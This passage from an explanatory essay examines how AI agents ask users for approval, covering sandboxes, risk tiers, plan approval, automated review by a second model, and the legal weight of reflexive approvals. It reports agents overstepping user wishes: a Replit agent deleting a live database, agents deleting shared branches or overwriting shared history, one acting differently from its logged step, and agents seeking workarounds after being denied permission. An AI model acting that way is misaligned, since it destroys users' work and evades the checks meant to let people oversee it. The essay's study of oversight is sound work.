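| Automated review | Lowers *b* for whatever runs without her | Some of the actions that the reviewing model blocks |

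### Containing the agent

A sandbox limits which files and network connections any command an agent runs can reach. By default, commands in Codex can read any file but write only in the project folder and a temporary folder, and they have no network access, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a practitioner's blog post. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page of the Codex documentation, explains that the agent works inside these limits and requests approval when it needs to cross them.

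With this sandbox, the command `rm -r build ../cache` would delete `build` and then fail on `../cache`, which is outside the project. The agent would have to ask before deleting the cache, and the prompt would cover only the part of the command that the programmer needed to notice.

A sandbox treats all actions inside its boundary alike, so an agent can still delete a week of work that the programmer hasn't saved elsewhere. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. A boundary can also be too wide. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues attribute the incident to a configuration that let the agent write to live systems during a development task.

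Sandboxes of this kind do little for an agent that handles email or payments, since its job is to act on the outside world, but other limits can take their place. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes nested limits that restrict file and network access and cap spending and the number of requests. A 50-dollar cap limits how much the user can lose by mistakenly approving a purchase, though it doesn't establish that she wants the purchase. Tighter limits also block more of the actions she wants, and Huang and Zhou say the central challenge is finding the tightest limits that still let the agent finish its task.

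### Sorting by reversibility and reach

Huang and Zhou also describe an "approval gate" that works much like Claude Code's permission rules, with a person deciding whatever no rule has settled. They classify actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage they would do. Applied to everyday tasks, with reach standing in for damage, this gives roughly the following:

| | Affects only the user's own work | Affects other people, money or shared systems |
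|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Run: edit a file that has a saved version | Run and notify: move a meeting in a shared calendar |
| Hard to undo | Ask: delete files that have no copy | Always ask: send a message, pay someone, delete customer records |

The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* uses similar tiers. Agents may read without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, possibly from several people. It recommends pausing agents only "where human judgment actually changes the outcome", which is close to the rule above. If nobody answers in time, it recommends asking someone else or defaulting to a safe choice, usually blocking the action.

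The lower tiers fit the rule less well. If a coding agent needed a reviewer for every low-risk change, people would again face hours of prompts. Anthropic's automated mode lets Claude edit files inside the project without review, because the user can inspect the edits and go back to an earlier version. Reading deserves more care than AWS gives it, since nobody can undo a read. In Yan's study, both actions that read private information were overreach, and a tier that lets all reading through would have missed them.

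AWS recommends using fixed rules to assign each action to a tier. A language model may at most suggest a tier, which the rules then check. Fixed rules are predictable but crude. They can recognize a payment, but not that it is the user's usual monthly payment to the landlord. Huang and Zhou warn that rules with fine distinctions become a burden to maintain.

Designers can also move an action to a lower tier by making it reversible. Claude can move Gmail messages to the trash but can't permanently delete them, for example, so it doesn't need to ask before discarding old mail. Mail software could hold an agent's messages for ten minutes before sending them, but this protects the user only if she notices a mistake in time.

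### Approving a plan

A user can approve a whole plan before the agent starts. She answers once, while she is still thinking about what she wants, and can object to the approach as well as to a single step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, so they are willing to use this option. Wang and colleagues propose that, before starting a task, software look for ambiguities in it and ask the user about them. For the disk-space task, it could ask whether other projects use the cache.

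An approved plan can still be ambiguous. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on her own machine. A plan would have let her correct any misunderstanding only if it named the server's branches instead of repeating her phrase.

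The agent can also depart from a good plan. When people watched commercial agents for the study described next, the agents' most frequent error was carrying out a different step from the one they described. In a travel task, the log recorded that the agent had clicked 4 July, but the screen showed 9 July. A user who had approved a plan to start the trip on 4 July would have got the wrong dates. In the invoice case that Hossain and colleagues describe, the plan would probably have been "send the auditor a summary", which was what the user wanted.

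Plan approval therefore works best when the software can detect that an action falls outside the plan and ask for approval again. Detecting this is easy if the plan names a recipient or a budget, but if it names a goal, somebody has to judge whether the action serves that goal.

### Where to check during a task

Software can pause for approval at a few chosen points, rather than once at the start or at every step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where these points should be. They began by watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks. Seven disliked checking only at the end, and one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself". When a result was wrong, people typically reviewed the agent's steps from the beginning, found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from there.

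Their model assumes that one error spoils every later step. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent takes *n* steps between two checks. The expected time for that stretch, not counting the agent's first attempt at the work, is:

*t*(confirm) + Σ *p*ᵐ⁻¹(1 − *p*) × [*m* × *t*(diagnose) + *t*(correct) + (*n* − *m* + 1) × *t*(redo)]

The sum runs over *m*, the position of the first error, from 1 to *n*. The terms in brackets are the time to look through the steps up to the error, explain the correction, and redo the spoiled steps. Checking more often adds confirming time but leaves less to search and redo after an error. The program works backward from the last step to find the schedule with the shortest expected total time, including the work that remains after each correction.

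Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Each check was 38% shorter because people had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

The time saved by scheduled checks depended on when the agent went wrong. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. This supports asking early in a task, when a misunderstanding can still affect every later step.

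The study offers less evidence about harmful actions. It compared the schedule with a single check at the end, not with a prompt before every action. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, and the only consequence of an error was lost time. The model places hardly any checks on an agent that almost never fails, even if one of those rare failures would send money to a stranger. Zhou and colleagues recognize this and suggest that the model also account for money and risk, with mandatory checks before high-stakes actions.

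Their participants also misjudged where checks belonged. Many considered filling a shopping cart trivial and expected few checks there, although agents often failed at it. Users who choose their own checkpoints may therefore put checks in the wrong places.

### A model in the user's place

Under automated review, a model judges each action before it runs, instead of the user. Anthropic tested its version on the 1,053 planted commands from its experiment with paid testers. Automated review blocked 937 (89%), while the testers blocked 13.6%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved and let through six that a tester had stopped.

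Automated review missed 116 commands. The testers caught 5% of these, a smaller share than they caught overall, so prompting a person about everything the model had allowed would have added very little protection. The commands the model missed may have been harder to recognize or looked less alarming to everyone.

The 89% comes from planted commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. In an earlier, smaller test, automated review missed 17% of 52 real cases of Claude overstepping what a user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In the same evaluation, automated review blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. The 17% and 0.4% rates together imply a sensitivity of about 3.6, twice that of the volunteers who used the ledger, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were so different.

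Among the flagged real sessions described earlier, 2.4% of those with automated review contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so those who chose automated review may have had safer projects or habits. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is another reason for caution.

Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined among the 52 cases, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic writes that automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

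OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) presents it as a safer default for coding agents. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. OpenAI reports that sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approved around 99% of requests. Like a person's approval rate, the 99% figure doesn't show what share of the actions people would want stopped are caught. OpenAI says the reviewer catches "many" of them, which doesn't give the share either.

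Automated review changes the purpose of asking the user. Suppose the software blocked actions at the rates in Anthropic's small test, and one request in 2,000 was harmful. Out of 200 requests a day, it would block about one, and about one blocked action in eleven would be harmful. If every block went to the user, she would get about one prompt a day, and harmful actions would be nearly 200 times as common among those prompts as among all requests. But the software would already have stopped these actions, so her answer could only confirm or undo the block. A reflexive yes would then be worse than no prompt, and the prompt should make clear that approving the action overrides a refusal.

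In practice, she sees fewer blocks than that. Claude Code usually looks for a safer route by itself or asks her directly. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article, describes some customers who decide for themselves which actions a person should check. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses automated review for all his coding but personally checks review comments before Claude sends them to colleagues. A manager at the health company Garner Health set automated review not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every call by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers, so they don't represent users in general, but all three have a person check actions that are hard to undo.

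### How the defaults changed

Most people never change a default, so the default largely determines which actions reach them. In March 2026, Anthropic released automated review as an option that teams could use only with an administrator's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). By default, Claude Code asked before every file change and shell command.

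On 7 August, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed that the change took effect on 14 August. Users who had set another default might be asked once whether to switch. Large companies, and customers who reach Claude through cloud providers, still had to turn it on, though Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now describes it as the built-in starting mode in the terminal and the code editor VS Code. On 22 October, the company said it would extend the default the following week to most Claude apps on the same three plans. Many people who use those apps don't write software.

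OpenAI has moved less far. It released Auto-review in April, but Michael and Roesner found it switched off by default when they tested Codex in May and June. OpenAI's documentation calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who answers a request but not the sandbox. According to Vaughan, Codex had also dropped its "full-auto" command-line option by the end of August. Codex therefore reduces prompts mainly through its sandbox, and the user chooses who reviews requests to go outside it.

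OpenAI's other products differ in when they ask for approval. ChatGPT is strict about asking in its ordinary chat mode. But in agent mode, where it controls a remote browser, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking.

The evidence on Google and Microsoft is weaker. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* says both companies have turned against constant approval, but relies on statements by executives. Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said cyber defence had moved from human-led to AI-led, with people overseeing it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued for turning a company's accumulated judgement into AI systems that improve with use. Both were describing how companies should run their operations, so their statements don't establish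 what a Google or Microsoft agent asks its user before it deletes a file.

### Is human approval indispensable?

Wang and colleagues argue against relying on a model alone to check an agent's actions. They say users' instructions are a poor standard for the model to check against, because they are imprecise and omit information that depends on who the user is and what she considers off limits. The checking model may also share the agent's weaknesses. They add that a limit the user states directly leaves less to guess than one a model infers. They also treat industry practice as a natural experiment. In April 2026, 15 of the 21 products they examined used approval prompts, and none relied on a model alone.

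Later releases have made the last argument out of date. Claude Code offered automated review before April, and it is now the default for many users. Wang and colleagues also wrote that no product adjusted its prompts to the risk of each action, but Anthropic and OpenAI now both do this in some form. Wang and colleagues could fairly reply that these products still use rules or sandboxes and sometimes ask the user, so the model doesn't decide alone. But if industry practice counted as evidence before, it should still count now that most users of these products no longer approve most actions.

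Wang and colleagues are still right that a model can lack information only the user has. Even a better model couldn't determine whether a user wants the lounge pass if she has never mentioned it. That is a reason to ask her about things only she knows, but most prompts in a coding session are about other things. Whether a command is destructive doesn't depend on her wishes, and the planted-command test suggests that a model can judge this better than a busy person. Wang and colleagues also recommend approving low-risk actions automatically, so their position is closer to the rule for asking than the word "indispensable" suggests.

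One response to the objection that human approval can't scale is that researchers improved browser warnings by simplifying them and showing them less often. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because the redesign improved people's choices more than their understanding, and agent prompts seldom include a choice that is safe for everyone.

Michael and Roesner also care about users' control but object to relying so heavily on users' answers. They argue that commercial agents force a choice between frequent prompts, which wear people out, and review by a model that users can hardly see into or adjust. Codex's Auto-review, for example, applied to every tool in a session or to none. They prefer fixed rules that users can understand and change. None of the 21 academic designs they surveyed combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

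The choice is now less stark in Claude Code, which they discussed but didn't test. Its ask and deny rules still apply under automated review, so a user can hand over routine commands and keep a prompt for payments, as the Garner Health manager did for messages. Their complaint about transparency matters more now that automated review is a default. The user may get an explanation when it blocks an action, as one of Vorwerck's interviewees reports, but learns nothing when it allows one, even if the model nearly blocked it.

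Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues for fewer approvals. He compares repeated approval to alarms in an emergency room, where a nurse responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false ones, eventually misses a real emergency. He told The Register that people reviewing agents do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului*, a Romanian report on his argument, adds that he would keep approval for when it is absolutely necessary. An agent that sorts documents could work fairly freely, while one that can delete databases or transfer money would face much stricter limits.

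Amazon replaces most approval prompts with layers of restriction: fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions generated for each task. Brandwine admits that none of this is foolproof. He says an agent denied permission to delete a database looks for another way, and that explaining the reason for the ban works much better than the ban alone.

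He argues from experience, and the measurements support him only in part. Anthropic's testers got worse as prompts accumulated, but they hadn't done well at the start. This suggests that cutting the number of prompts won't be enough, and that the few that remain will also need better information and a form people don't associate with routine approvals.

Amazon has meanwhile required more reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, after a series of incidents that internal documents linked to such changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon maintains that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had acted on inaccurate advice from an agent. The new reviews are compatible with Brandwine's view, because a senior engineer judges the finished change once, as a whole and before it reaches customers, and doesn't have to approve each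 command the agent ran.

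## What a reflexive approval counts for in law and responsibility

An approval that catches no problems may still authorize the action, which is the second purpose of a prompt. That depends partly on which law applies, because contract law and data protection law differ greatly in how they treat people who agree without reading.

### Agreeing without reading

In *L'Estrange v Graucob*, an English case from 1934, a café owner signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading the small print. The machine broke down, but a clause on the form excluded any implied warranty, and the court held her to it. Unless there was fraud or misrepresentation, a signature binds the signer whether or not she read the document. Consumer law has since limited what such clauses can do, though the basic rule still holds because the other party can see the signature but not what the signer was thinking.

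A user who taps "yes" by reflex when her agent asks to buy a flight has probably bought it. The airline may not know that there was a prompt. Software can also bind a company when nobody approved what it did. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made an airline compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

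The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) asks more of a yes. A company needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data, and one of them is consent, which must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on consent (2020) explain each requirement. The Board brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Here is how a reflexive approval of an agent's action would do if the same standard applied:

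| Requirement | What the guidelines ask for | A reflexive approval |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | A real choice, with no penalty for refusing | Usually passes, but doubtful if an employer expects her to keep the agent moving |
| Specific | Agreement to a stated purpose, and new consent for a new purpose | Passes for one action, usually fails for "allow from now on" |
| Informed | A plain account of who will use which data, and why | Fails if the prompt shows only a command or a file name |
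| Unambiguous | A deliberate act, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count | Probably passes, since she pressed the button |

For most agent prompts, the GDPR's consent standard is only a comparison. The GDPR doesn't apply to deleting a folder of build files, and a company that does handle personal data may rely on another legal ground, such as the need to carry out a contract. But the standard has been in use for years, and it addresses how much one yes covers, a question agent makers have mostly settled by themselves.

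Under the GDPR, one consent can cover many operations that serve the same purpose, so an agent that reads 40 emails to find a flight confirmation would need one consent, not 40. If it later searched the same mailbox to fill in a form, it would need another. Asking for consent to each action is therefore stricter than the GDPR requires within a task. A rule that allows every Python command is much looser, because it covers any purpose.

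People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. In one of the Board's examples, a music festival breaks this rule because customers agree to marketing with a click but have to phone a call centre during office hours to withdraw. Claude Cowork would have done badly by this standard when Michael and Roesner examined it, since users could not withdraw a folder permission from an old session within the app.

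### Click fatigue and cookie banners

The Board's guidelines discuss "click fatigue", in which people get so many consent requests that the requests lose their warning effect and go unread. The Board considers this a particular risk because companies usually ask for consent to do things that would be unlawful without it. It says the companies that ask must find a solution.

The guidelines judge consent mainly by the request, including its wording and whether refusing has negative consequences, and they don't treat a click as invalid because the user was tired of being asked. This test is practical because a regulator can inspect a screen but not a user's state of mind. However, it misses cases where a company makes every request clear but sends so many that nobody reads them.

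The best-known result is the cookie banner, which asks website visitors to let the site store small files on their devices, often to track them for advertising. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a field experiment with randomized banners in which people accepted all cookies more than half the time, even when the design didn't push them to. Putting an option behind extra clicks moved many people to whichever option was easier to reach. Kate Klonick, a law professor, argues in *Ban Cookie Banners* that the endless clicking has made people cynical about consent. If she is right, users may bring that cynicism to their agent's first prompt.

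The European Commission proposed a remedy in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that one aim was to "limit consent fatigue". People would have set their preference once, for example in their browser, and websites would have had to respect it. In a joint opinion, *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor strongly supported the goal of reducing consent fatigue and cookie banners.

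The member states' governments did not accept the browser setting. Their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU (2026) announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook*, removes the proposal entirely, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Germany and France had opposed the proposal, warning that it would harm European businesses, according to the German report *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The Council would instead widen the list of cookies that need no consent, such as those for measuring audiences or keeping a device secure (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*).

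The Council also wants to let people refuse with one click and to bar websites from asking again for the same purpose for at least four months afterwards. The Commission had proposed six months, according to *Datenschutz oder Profit* in the Austrian magazine Kosmo.

None of this was law in December 2026, so the existing cookie rules still applied. The European Parliament has to adopt its own position before talks can start, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (24 November 2026). That is expected in February 2027, according to the German report.

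The ban on asking again after a refusal would work well for AI agents, because users could then stop repeated prompts without granting permanent approval.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Consent rules protect the person who consents, whereas the EU's AI Act requires human oversight mainly to protect other people, such as job applicants or patients. Under Article 14, the makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The makers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces.

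High-risk systems include AI used to select job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. The article doesn't cover an ordinary coding or email agent, but it would normally cover one that ranks job applications. The employer using that agent would have to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. After this year's amendments, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

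It is also unclear how much awareness would help. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on the makers and neglects other causes of the bias, such as the setting in which people use the system. An employer who sets a quota of 300 applications a day could make a well-designed interface ineffective. Research on habituation adds to the doubt, because people can know that a prompt is serious and still respond to it as they do to the others.

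The Act has a more concrete rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately verified it. A regulator can check whether this procedure was followed, but the rule can't ensure that either person looks carefully, and each may relax because the other is checking too.

### Who gets the blame

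Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks policies that require people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and the agency and the software's supplier escape much of the responsibility. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

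This argument's strength depends on what would happen without the requirement. If the agency would have abandoned the algorithm, the requirement has let a harmful system through, but if it would have used the algorithm anyway, even a weak check is better than none. The second case seems more realistic for coding agents, since companies have used automated review to let agents act without asking a person. Green's worry applies better to a bank or hospital that could not defend using an agent unless a person signed off on each decision.

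His demand for evidence applies to agents either way. Anthropic's planted-command test is the kind of study he asks for. A company that has seen how badly its testers did on it can't reasonably offer the same kind of prompt as its main safeguard.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares a person in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. When a complex automated system fails, the public tends to blame the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it, and this protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

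One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which early accounts blamed the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. An approval prompt that shows a command but not its effect puts the user in much the same situation.

Sometimes the operator does deserve part of the blame. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, named her inattention as the probable cause. She could have stopped the car, but Uber had given her a task at which people predictably fail,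 and the board also found that the company had not guarded adequately against drivers becoming complacent about the automation.

A programmer who approves a destructive command after 200 harmless ones is in a similar situation. Blaming her alone would leave the same approval process in place for the next programmer.

### What providers' terms put on the user

Agent providers revise their terms often, but the terms tend to put the responsibility on the user. In its consumer terms in late 2025, Anthropic made users responsible for all the actions Claude took for them and warned that these actions might contain errors or not work as intended. In its security documentation for Claude Code at the time, it told users that they were responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. In its general terms from the same period, OpenAI told users to evaluate the output before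 relying on it, with human review where appropriate.

Terms like Anthropic's make the user responsible for every action, so whether she approved a particular one hardly matters between her and the company. She is still responsible for an agent's actions when automated review replaces most requests for her approval.

Terms don't bind outsiders, however, such as a customer whose records the agent deletes. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also limits their effect. It treats software as a product and forbids companies to exclude their liability by contract, and member states had to apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026. It also covers the loss of data that people don't use for work, so someone who lost family photographs because of a defect in an agent might have a claim whatever the terms said.

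A court can reduce her compensation if her own fault contributed to the loss, and the company would presumably point to her approval. She could respond by citing the company's own research. If most professional testers approve a clearly dangerous command, approving one is weak evidence that she was unusually careless. No one yet knows how courts will weigh these arguments.

### What a recorded approval is still good for

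One serious reply to Green and Elish is that an approval can be useful even if it almost never changes the outcome. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, writes that a bank's checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even when people rarely intervene, but that the bank should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

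Recording approvals can deter people. An employee who wants to pay a friend's company through the expenses agent will hesitate if her name goes on the payment. Honest reviewers may also take more care, as the participants in Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón's study did. But deterrence doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes or stop an outside attacker who will never be held accountable.

Naming an approver also settles in advance who has to explain the decision and put things right. This is fair when the approver has the authority to refuse and enough time and information to judge, as a manager who signs off expense claims usually does. When she has none of these, the record of her approval only makes her easier to blame.

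Approval records can also protect the approver. If a log shows that the software sent her 200 prompts in an afternoon and she answered most within a second, the log is evidence against her, but also against whoever designed a process that depended on her reading them. Without the log, the company could claim that she had reviewed each one.

Keeping people in the process only for the record is expensive. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20 to 25% for the AI model. If the purpose is accountability, one signature on a day's payments may work as well as a hundred separate approvals.

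### What the record should hold

Many approval logs hold only a name, a time and the word "approved", which is too little to show what the person agreed to. The GDPR sets a higher standard, because the company has to prove that it obtained consent. The European Data Protection Board suggests keeping information about the session and a copy of what the person saw at the time, and says that pointing to a correctly configured website isn't enough.

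In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, proposes something similar for agents. In his example, an employee asks an agent to get her access to a dashboard. The agent shows her exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the software records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the action she has allowed, submitting one request for viewing access. The permission expires if the agent doesn't use it, and any change to the dashboard or the level of access needs a new confirmation. The system that receives the request compares it with the record and accepts it only once.

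The software can also use the record to enforce the approval. In the invoice case that Hossain and colleagues describe, it could store the prompt as the user saw it, the auditor's address, an expiry time of ten minutes and a fingerprint of `report.csv` (a short code calculated from the file's contents). Before sending the email, it would calculate the fingerprint again and block the email if the agent had changed the file after the approval. If the file had contained the raw rows from the start, the fingerprints would match and the email would go out. The record would then show that the prompt had given the user only a file name, which would matter a great deal in deciding who was at fault.

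The agent must not be able to create or change the record. Vuppala points out that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button. For riskier actions he would require something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint scan, and would log refused calls where the agent can't edit them. A scan proves that a person was there but not that she read anything, and people can learn to touch a sensor as automatically as they press a key.

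Recording how long she took to answer would help show whether she read the prompt, but it would also let her employer monitor her work second by second. The Board doubts that employees can freely consent to such monitoring, and it warns companies against collecting more data than they need to prove consent. A company could keep the times only for high-risk approvals, or look at them only after an incident.
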